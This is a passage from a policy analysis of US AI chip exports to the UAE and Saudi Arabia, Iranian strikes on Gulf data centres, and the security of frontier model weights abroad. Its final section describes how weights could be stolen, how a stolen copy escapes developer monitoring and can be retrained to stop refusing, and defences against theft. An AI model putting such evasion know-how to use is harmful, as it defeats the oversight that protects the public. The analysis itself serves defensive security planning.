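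Helberg had answered a similar charge in February, saying that accusations of improper conduct assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have got, whereas the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. The November 2025 authorisations give his argument some support, because Humain, which had no part in the World Liberty purchase, got permission for as many chips as G42 on the same day.

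That comparison does not work for the July rule, which favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia. The UAE's help in the war or its military partnership with the United States could explain the difference, but neither explains why BIS singled out MGX. BIS promised favourable review in one sentence of the rule's explanation, without giving a reason, and Morgan Lewis notes that it is not in the regulatory text. The promise could be an ordinary signal to a major investor in the campus. But MGX had given the president's family so much business that naming it without explanation was almost certain to raise suspicion.

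Just Security expected political scrutiny to intensify if Congress changed hands in the November 2026 elections. Congress did change hands, and Democrats will control its committees from January 2027, three months before the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire. BIS may therefore have to explain publicly what "become U.S. companies" means and whether the two firms have done so.

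## Saudi Arabia: Humain and case-by-case licences

On the same day in November 2025, Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and G42 each got permission to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia chips. Eight months later BIS exempted G42 from licensing, but Humain still has to apply for a licence to buy more. It has announced plans for many times that number and hopes to sell much of the computing power abroad.

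### What Humain is and who owns it

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, which builds data centres and develops Arabic-language AI models, according to The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"*. Humain also sells a chatbot and its own line of computers. By September 2026 it was preparing to offer shares to the public, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) gives no date or size for the sale.

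The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, backs Humain. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (October 2026) described the fund as Humain's owner, but Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says the oil company Aramco holds a 49% stake. The difference matters more to lenders than to export officials, because the Saudi state also controls Aramco.

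### Selling computing power abroad

Humain aims to have 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to Fortune (2025). Saudi Arabia could not use that much itself. By the rough method applied earlier to the UAE, even 35,000 GB300s could run a chatbot for about 1.5 billion people, some 40 times the kingdom's population.

Most of the customers Humain has announced are foreign. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, plans to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh and sell the computing power "to customers worldwide", according to Channel Post MEA's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, became the first customer for a campus that Humain plans at Neom, on the Red Sea coast (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

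In August 2026 Together AI, a neocloud in San Francisco, announced a 250-megawatt (MW) data centre with Humain. One attraction of building in Saudi Arabia is that American communities increasingly resist data centres, as the Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* notes. The partners expect more than $5 billion of revenue a year. That looks high for chip rental alone, since 250 MW could run about 100,000 GB300s, which would bring in $2.6 billion a year at $3 an hour each. But Together AI also sells access to finished models, which can earn more than renting out chips, and newer chips would rent for more.

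Aramco's venture-capital arm led an $800 million investment in Together AI a month before the deal, according to Middle East AI News. Saudi money is therefore helping to finance a company that will use Saudi data centres, which makes the deal weaker evidence of outside demand.

### What Humain has planned and what it has received

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. By November the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years. They would cost $27 billion at the price of GB300s in Megaspeed's orders, roughly $45,000 each. But the 600,000 include chips for data centres in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain was therefore not planning to import all of them into Saudi Arabia, and those that stay in America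 need no export licence.

Power figures and chip counts marked "about" in the table are estimates that assume 2.5 kilowatts per chip, except for the figure of 27,000, which comes from Humain.

| Status | Project | Chips | Power | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 600,000 | About 1,500 MW | November 2025 |
| Planned | Data centre with xAI | About 200,000 | 500 MW | November 2025 |
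| Planned | AWS site in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 | – | November 2025 |
| Planned | Data centre with Together AI | About 100,000 | 250 MW | August 2026 |
| Planned | Further Nvidia systems | About 27,000 | Up to 84 MW | October 2026 |
| Licensed | First authorisation for Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | About 90 MW | November 2025 |
| Delivered | Chips under that authorisation | Imports allowed to begin, no total | – | August 2026 |
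| Running | AMD MI355X systems | No total | – | August 2026 |

These plans overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. For example, the first chips for the xAI site are the same 18,000 GB300s that Nvidia had announced in May, according to Humain's release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, intends to train future versions of its Grok model there. The whole authorisation would fill less than a fifth of the site. A year after the announcement, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still described the site as a future project.

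There is little evidence of deliveries. Techstrong.it reported in August 2026 that US approval had enabled Humain to begin importing the 35,000 chips, but did not confirm that they had arrived. The best evidence that Humain has working hardware comes from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. At the end of August, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were live and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). The MI355X is far above the US control threshold, so someone must have obtained a licence to send those chips to Saudi Arabia. AMD and Humain have a $10 billion plan for 500 MW over five years, but it is unclear how much of that capacity was running.

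Construction may also be behind schedule. In August 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each with up to 100 MW, to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). In October 2026 Humain was inviting bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, at an estimated cost of $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). The tender could be for an additional site, in which case it would not show a delay.

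Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia is much smaller than its earlier ones but more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 14 MW of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips from late 2026 and 70 MW of its next generation, Vera Rubin, in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity, and Humain's own cloud service would get the other 20 MW. Both of these projects still depended on final agreements.

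That plan may already need more than the first authorisation. Commerce approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that it counts computing power. Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, compared with 15,000 trillion for a GB300. On that measure, the 21,000 Rubin chips in the plan would count as

21,000 × 35,000 ÷ 15,000 = 49,000 GB300s

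before adding the B300s or any AMD chips. Either Humain or its American customer would then have to get another licence.

Recent loans also suggest that Humain is buying chips in modest batches while preparing for many more. In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that $293 million of this is for chips using about 25 MW, excluding cooling, and $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually supply 1,000 MW. A GB300 needs about 1.9 kW, excluding cooling, so 25 MW could run about 13,000 of them. At Megaspeed's prices those would cost nearly $600 million, about half of which Humain would have to find elsewhere.

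### The conditions on the licence

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list the security and reporting requirements attached to the approval. It said that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details were probably unsettled when the department announced the deal. Soliman called the conditions a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them. There are good reasons to keep guard arrangements and network designs secret, but those reasons apply much less to rules on who may rent the chips.

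G42's licences limited remote access by Chinese companies, so Humain's probably do too. Such a limit is harder to apply when the customer is another cloud company. If Humain rents chips to a neocloud that serves thousands of developers, Humain's customer list shows only the neocloud. BIS would also need the neocloud's records to find a Chinese developer renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The November 2026 rule on large rentals has the same problem.

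The department's statement contains no pledge by Humain to avoid Chinese suppliers. Humain's main hardware partners are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco, which is good evidence of what it intends to use. A binding promise could also cover cameras, cooling controls and maintenance contractors. Another PIF company, the electronics manufacturer Alat, came closer to such a promise in May 2024, when its head told Bloomberg that it would divest from China if Washington asked, but his offer does not bind Humain.

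### Chinese technology in the kingdom

Chinese cloud companies were operating in Saudi Arabia before Humain existed. Alibaba has offered cloud services there since 2022 through a joint venture whose Saudi partners include the telecoms company STC, and Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh in 2023. Some Saudi companies also use Chinese AI models, and Fortune reports that Aramco has been open about using DeepSeek's. The magazine also reports that the kingdom has agreements with China to transfer defence technology.

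Saudi Arabia's ties to China carry different risks. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so Aramco can download a model and run it on its own machines without giving China any computing power. American officials may dislike losing the business to a Chinese developer, but no chips are diverted. Diversion would be a concern if Alibaba or Huawei could rent Humain's chips, or if Huawei equipment in the same data centre gave outsiders access to the network. Defence agreements raise another concern, because a Saudi agency with lawful access to the chips might share what it learns with a Chinese partner.

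Saudi investors have also financed Chinese AI. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a fund within Aramco's venture arm, had invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025. If Aramco does own nearly half of Humain, one of Humain's largest shareholders has backed a company that the United States now blacklists. This gives BIS reason to ask about Humain's shareholders as well as its suppliers, though it is not evidence that Humain has shared chips with China.

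Humain can now offer Saudi customers an alternative to DeepSeek. In September 2026 it agreed to host models from Reflection AI, an American developer that, like DeepSeek, releases its models' weights, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

### Why the UAE got an exemption and Saudi Arabia did not

The legal reason is that Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4, which the UAE left in July 2026. However, the UAE's exemption depends on a list of named buyers, and BIS could write a similar list for Saudi Arabia without changing the country's group.

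The difference also affects American companies. Under the rules of July and November 2026, Amazon can equip its own data centres in Abu Dhabi or Johor without a licence if it is not serving large Chinese customers. It appears to need a licence in Riyadh, because the exemption for American buyers in Malaysia and four other countries does not cover Saudi Arabia.

The UAE was the first Arab state to join the favoured group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). BIS explained in the Federal Register why it favoured the UAE but did not compare it with Saudi Arabia, so any account of why Saudi Arabia was left out is partly guesswork.

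The UAE's wartime cooperation could explain why the Commerce Department treated G42 and Humain differently, and the timing fits. In November 2025, before the war with Iran, the department approved equal amounts of chips for the two companies on the same general terms. It treated them differently only after the UAE had supported the American operation. However, Saudi Arabia also has close military ties with Washington, and Trump named it a major non-NATO ally in November 2025. The timing also fits other explanations, since G42 announced its chip-monitoring plan in February 2026, between the two decisions.

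Investment explains less of the difference in how the two countries were treated. BIS valued Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May 2025, according to Economy Middle East's *PIF’s HUMAIN and NVIDIA to launch 18,000 GPU AI supercomputer*, and the crown prince raised the promise to nearly $1 trillion that November. Humain also plans to build data centres in the United States. Money already invested is worth more than a promise, but if investment had been decisive, the Saudis would probably have received a smaller concession rather than none.

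The UAE's earlier assurances are probably a better explanation. G42 had been giving them since 2023, whereas Humain was only 14 months old when BIS issued the July rule. For Emirati companies seeking the rule's wider trade privileges, BIS said it would consider each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", and Humain had little track record. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025 (SpaceDaily), six months after the Emirati agreement.

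Ownership may also matter. A reported promise would give Americans majority ownership of G42, but Humain is not known to have made a similar one. Its planned share sale could bring in American investors, but selling a minority of the shares would leave the Saudi state in control.

Licensing slows Humain down. Just Security notes that after the May 2025 agreements, approvals for the Gulf took until November. A similar delay to the American customer's 50 MW, or about 15,000 Rubin chips, would cost nearly $200 million in lost rent at $3 per chip-hour. But licensing also lets BIS check how Humain has used one batch of chips before approving the next, which it can no longer do with G42. If Humain needs another licence to serve that customer by its target of June 2027, BIS will have to decide at about the time G42's exemption expires.

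## Gulf data centres in the 2026 war with Iran

Advanced chips exported to the Gulf under US licences are still vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and in September Amazon said some of its customers' data there had been permanently lost. Construction of the Abu Dhabi AI campus continued, although officials began to reconsider its layout.

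The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and its drones also hit civilian airports and seaports in the Gulf states. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April but exchanged fire again in June. On 8 July, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), Iran attacked American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait after new US strikes, and President Trump said the ceasefire was over. In November Trump put off further strikes but kept up a naval blockade in the Strait of Hormuz (Holland, Ehab and Cornwell, *Trump says he will hold off on fresh Iran strikes for now*, 2026). By 2 December he was no longer seeking an agreement, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026). The threat to Gulf data centres therefore remains.

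### Confirmed damage and Iranian claims

The first strike came on 1 March, at about 4:30 pm in the UAE. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off both the mains power and the backup generators, which would have kept the site running through an ordinary power cut.

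Within two days AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company expected a prolonged recovery. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

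Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food-delivery services went down or ran badly, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The US military, which uses AWS in part to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model, did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

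Later events in Bahrain are less clear. Drone activity disrupted AWS there again in late March, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify this (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Three days later the Guards said they had destroyed the remaining building, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026).

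| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE | AWS |
| Early March | Drone strike nearby damages an AWS facility in Bahrain | AWS |
| Late March | Drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | Amazon, through the press |
| April | A second group of AWS data centres in Bahrain fails, taking the whole region offline | Trade press |
| April | Threats against Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google | Revolutionary Guards |
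| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's main site in Bahrain | Revolutionary Guards only |
| 24 July | Missiles destroy Amazon's remaining building in Bahrain | Revolutionary Guards only |
| 15 September | AWS cannot recover data held only in Bahrain or in one part of its UAE region | AWS |

The September announcement does not establish whether the July claims are true. AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so its data could have been unrecoverable even without a cruise missile strike.

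AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart for one group to survive a local accident at another. In the UAE, it lost the data that was stored in one of the three zones and nowhere else. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, it was still working on the other two. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, partly by restoring backups. AWS promised to give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

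These were general cloud data centres, and AWS has not said how many AI chips it lost, if any. The attacks are still good evidence of what could happen to an AI campus, which needs the same kinds of buildings and electrical equipment.

### Why a large AI campus is hard to protect

A data-centre campus that uses hundreds of megawatts can't be moved, and anyone with commercial satellite images can find it and see its substations and cooling equipment. Abu Dhabi is about 240 kilometres from the Iranian mainland. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in about 80 minutes, and a ballistic missile would take a few minutes.

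Air defences have to stop nearly every drone. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones at a campus and the defenders shoot down each one with 90% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Even if air defences have a 99% chance of intercepting each drone, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 18%. OODA Loop's *Iranian Drones Challenge Gulf’s Air Defenses* describes the drones as hard to intercept and easy to produce in large numbers. At a rough but commonly quoted price of $35,000 each, about a hundred drones cost as much as one GB300 rack. Iran can therefore keep attacking for a long time while saving its better missiles for selected targets, a pattern that CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* also describes.

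An attacker can stop the chips working without hitting them, by disabling their cooling. A GB300 rack gives off about 140 kilowatts of heat. If its cooling system failed, 100 litres of water in the pipes would warm by 20°C in a minute, so the rack would have to shut down almost at once. The chips would probably survive, but they would be unusable until engineers repaired the cooling. Much of the cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, where its fans and thin metal pipes are easy to damage.

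Substations are also outdoors, and several buildings may share one. Large transformers often take more than a year to replace because manufacturers build them to order. In wartime, replacements could take longer to reach Abu Dhabi, since heavy equipment normally comes by sea and ships must pass through the Strait of Hormuz to reach the UAE's largest port. Trucks could bring some of it from ports on the country's east coast, outside the strait.

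The campus also needs network cables to reach foreign customers. Undersea cables from the Gulf mostly pass through Hormuz or continue west through the Red Sea, so damage in a few places could cut or slow many connections at once. Such damage would disrupt a chatbot service immediately, but a training run could continue.

Replacing the chips might be the hardest part. One 100-megawatt building holds about 40,000 GB300s, worth $1.8 billion, which is more chips than BIS authorised for G42 in November 2025. G42 could order replacements without a licence until April 2027, but it would have to compete with every other buyer. Humain would have to compete too, and would probably need a new licence.

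Stargate UAE's size gives it some protection. If later buildings resemble the first two, the campus will have about ten. A small drone might start a fire in one and leave the others running, unless it hit a shared substation or cooling plant.

### Why backups protect data better than training runs

A bank that keeps copies of its records in several places, and can run its payment system from any of them, might have only a short interruption if a strike destroys one site. This works only if the same attack doesn't reach the other copies, and AWS designed its zones mainly for accidents. A fire in one zone does not make a fire in the next more likely, but a country that attacks one Amazon building may well attack another. AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its design could withstand. A copy in Europe or India would have been much safer, though some banks and government agencies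 must keep their data in the country.

An AI developer can back up a training run too, by regularly saving a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, which the developer could send abroad in about 19 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If it sent one every hour, it would lose little more than an hour of completed work in an attack.

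But the developer would still need somewhere to continue the run. Suppose a run needs all 35,000 of G42's authorised GB300s for 33 days, and Iran destroys the cluster on day 20. The developer would have to find a similar cluster for the last 13 days. That would be harder than finding backup servers for a bank, which needs relatively few, because hardly anyone keeps tens of thousands of advanced AI chips idle for emergencies.

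Dividing the run among several sites from the start would require very fast connections between them. If the 33-day run had 200,000 steps, each step would last about 14 seconds. After every step, each site would normally have to send corrections for all the weights, or about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. A connection of 1 terabit a second would take 16 seconds to send them, longer than the step itself. Ten such connections would reduce the delay to less than two seconds, so splitting a run between sites in the UAE is possible, but only with a lot of fibre.

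Splitting the run also makes interruptions more likely. If each site has a 5% chance of being hit during the run, using four sites instead of one raises the chance of an interruption from 5% to about 19%. Each attack would then destroy only a quarter of the chips, though, and the developer could restart the run on the rest at a slower pace. On average it would lose the same share of its chips either way, but with four sites it would be much less likely to lose all of them at once.

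A finished model is far easier to spread across several sites, and losing one of four would cut capacity by a quarter without stopping the service.

### What changed after the attacks

Emirati officials may spread out the later stages of the campus and are also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Putting the chips underground would protect the most expensive part of the campus. But nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt cluster would still need very large cooling equipment at the surface or pipes to the sea. Its power lines and substations would also be hard to bury.

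War also makes data centres harder to insure. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners need separate cover or a government guarantee. For a $30 billion project like Stargate UAE, each percentage point of annual premium would cost $300 million, or about 3% of the $10 billion a year that the chips could earn. The project could afford that, but insurers may be unwilling to cover so much property in one place. Abu Dhabi's state funds could bear the risk themselves, but a private neocloud that relied on bank loans probably couldn't. The war is therefore likely to increase the share of Gulf computing power owned by state-backed companies and the largest American ones.

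Gulf governments have also been strengthening their defences. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence cooperation agreement on 30 November, according to Borbon and colleagues. Saudi data centres face a threat from Yemen as well as Iran. In early December the Saudi-led coalition fighting Yemen's Houthis said it had destroyed two ballistic missile launchers just before an attack.

The best evidence of commercial hesitation is that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus (1 gigawatt), still hadn't signed a lease in September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. The war may be the reason, but OpenAI could also have been waiting for a better price or clearer export rules. AWS says it is still committed to the region and is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE, but it has given no date for full service.

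Meanwhile, construction continued, and Khazna finished the campus's first two buildings roughly on the schedule the partners had set before the war. On 10 July, two days after Trump declared the ceasefire over, BIS exempted G42 and other approved buyers in the UAE from chip licensing. Together AI announced its data centre with Humain in August.

### Is the Gulf safe enough for strategic computing?

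After the March attacks, some people in Washington called the Gulf's AI plans a strategic miscalculation and wanted to move AI work to safer places. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, disagrees. He argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran chose these targets to make people hesitate about building AI infrastructure in the UAE, and that the attempt failed. He rejects the call to relocate in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026).

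The continued investment supports Soliman's claim that Iran did not end the build-out, but it is weaker evidence that the sites are safe. Much of the money comes from Gulf governments, which have political reasons to build at home and may accept risks that a private investor would not. Together AI, for example, had just raised money from Aramco's venture arm. The July exemption is also weak evidence of safety. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the UAE could keep a data centre secure. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* quotes him from the Wall Street Journal.

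A commercial owner might still accept the risk of attack, despite the expense, to get power and permits sooner. If an attack had a 5% chance each year of destroying all $18 billion of chips in a 1-gigawatt cluster, the expected loss would be $900 million a year, or 9% of the assumed rent.

An annual average is misleading if the US government wants these chips for its own use in a crisis, because the danger is greatest during a war in the region, when Washington might need the computing power most. Companies could reasonably train commercial models in Abu Dhabi and keep checkpoints abroad, or run chatbots there that other sites could take over. It would be much harder to justify relying on the campus for something the United States could not do without in a war with Iran.

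OpenAI's decision on the lease will be a better test of commercial confidence than another BIS approval, because an Iranian attack on the campus would deprive OpenAI of computing power it was counting on.

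## Frontier AI models in foreign data centres: theft, host-state power and oversight

If OpenAI signs its lease in Abu Dhabi, it will have to decide which models to run there. Running an older model to serve local customers would put little at risk. But training or running its best model there would put that model's weights in a building owned by a foreign company, in a country whose government controls the police and the power supply. Other American developers in the Gulf face the same choice, and xAI already plans to train future versions of Grok in Saudi Arabia.

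### What a thief would get

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because whoever copies them can use the model almost without restraint. Criminals who use a model through the developer's service have to get past its refusals, and the developer can watch for misuse and close their accounts. The developer can't monitor or cut off a private copy, and retraining that copy to stop refusing takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original.

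Copying a model is also far cheaper than training one. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 GPU-hours, or $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of researchers and failed experiments. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

A Chinese company that stole such a model would still need many chips to serve millions of people or train a successor. But thirteen H100s can hold a copy, and a hacking unit or weapons laboratory could do a lot with a few hundred, so limits on chip exports would do little to contain the damage. The developer also could not get the weights back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, and the same is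 true after a theft.

A training site also holds other secrets, including code and the methods that made the model perform well. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal such "algorithmic insights" and describes these insights as harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely. A developer that only runs finished models in Abu Dhabi can keep most of this material in its home country.

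### Physical access and local staff

A developer can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in California, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Nvidia's recent chips partly solve this problem with confidential computing. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, after proving to the key's owner that it is running approved software. A technician who steals a hard drive therefore can't use the weights stored on it.

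Confidential computing works less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys and used them to fake the proof that a machine with Nvidia chips was protected. The attack requires physical access, so it should worry a developer more when someone else runs the data centre.

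Spies can also recruit or coerce staff to steal model weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and planting a candidate for a job, along with attacks through equipment suppliers. An engineer in Texas might also take a bribe, but the FBI would help the developer catch the spy. If the Emirati state tried to steal the weights, the developer would have to rely on that state's own police. G42's staff screening helps against Chinese intelligence, but not against G42's chairman, who is the UAE's national security adviser. No public evidence suggests that the Emirati government has tried to steal an American model.

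One good defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At four bytes a token, a small site that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If the operator caps the connection at that rate, a thief who takes over all of it needs about 290 days to get one terabyte out. A commercial site producing 10 million tokens a second needs a connection a thousand times as fast, which would let the thief take a terabyte in about seven hours.

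### How secure today's developers are

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. The right-hand column gives its rough measure of that attacker's resources.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
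| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

China could mount an operation of the last kind, and the best American model would be an obvious target. Developers are not ready for such an operation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 online analysis, puts frontier companies at about level 3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach level 5. These are outsiders' judgements, because companies keep the details of their security secret. No independent rating of the Abu Dhabi buildings appears to be public.

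RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could already use proven technology to build a level 5 site for running finished models. The site would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and would split the system into separate parts with strict rules for exchanging data. It would also have fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on who could enter, so it would be a poor fit for a popular chatbot. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Some of the design's features are hard to add later, and Khazna has already finished the campus's first two buildings.

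Cost is another obstacle. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

People who favour building in the Gulf can fairly reply that American sites have security failures too, so a US location is not enough to ensure security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Neither breach is known to have exposed a model's weights. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

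A well-guarded data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore be safer than a poorly guarded office in San Francisco. But a developer that runs its model in Abu Dhabi will normally keep a copy at home as well, so the foreign site adds to the total risk of theft. If each site had an independent 5% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of losing the weights from at least one would be nearly 10%.

### The repealed control on exporting weights

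The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for every destination because it reasoned that sending an advanced model to any foreign country, even an ally with good export controls, increased the risk of theft. It accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers well, but wanted the most advanced weights to leave the United States "only under stringent security conditions".

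Nobody ever had to comply, because in May 2025 the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the whole rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor whether the press release announcing this was itself legally a rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. BIS deleted the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, so Washington still controls the hardware much more tightly than the models.

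An American developer can probably now send its model weights to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence, unless it knows they are for a forbidden user or use. The same appears to be true of selling the weights to an ordinary company in China, though no leading American developer is likely to want to do so.

BIS could still intervene quickly, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bar covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular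 frontier model.

The government was concerned that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow. Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It withdrew all the controls about three weeks after imposing them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

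The June order was legally uncertain because it covered people who only sent questions to a model and read the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not an export, since the user never sees the weights or the code. By contrast, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. A letter telling a developer not to store its weights in Abu Dhabi would therefore be easier to defend in court than the June order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which could also strengthen the government's legal case for restricting the use of models.

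### Seizure, pressure and remote shut-off

If relations between Washington and Abu Dhabi collapsed and Emirati police took over the data centre hosting the model, the developer's engineers in America could withdraw the decryption keys and erase the weights remotely. The chips' memory also loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The police would then have the chips but no model. This protection fails if somebody has already copied the weights, or if the police cut the network cables first and keep the machines running.

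The developer could set the machines to stop unless they receive new permission from the United States every hour, so that no one could cut the cable and keep them running. But damage to an undersea cable would then shut down the site even if no one was trying to seize it, and the Gulf's cables run through a war zone. The developer would have to decide whether it was more worried about seizure or interrupted service.

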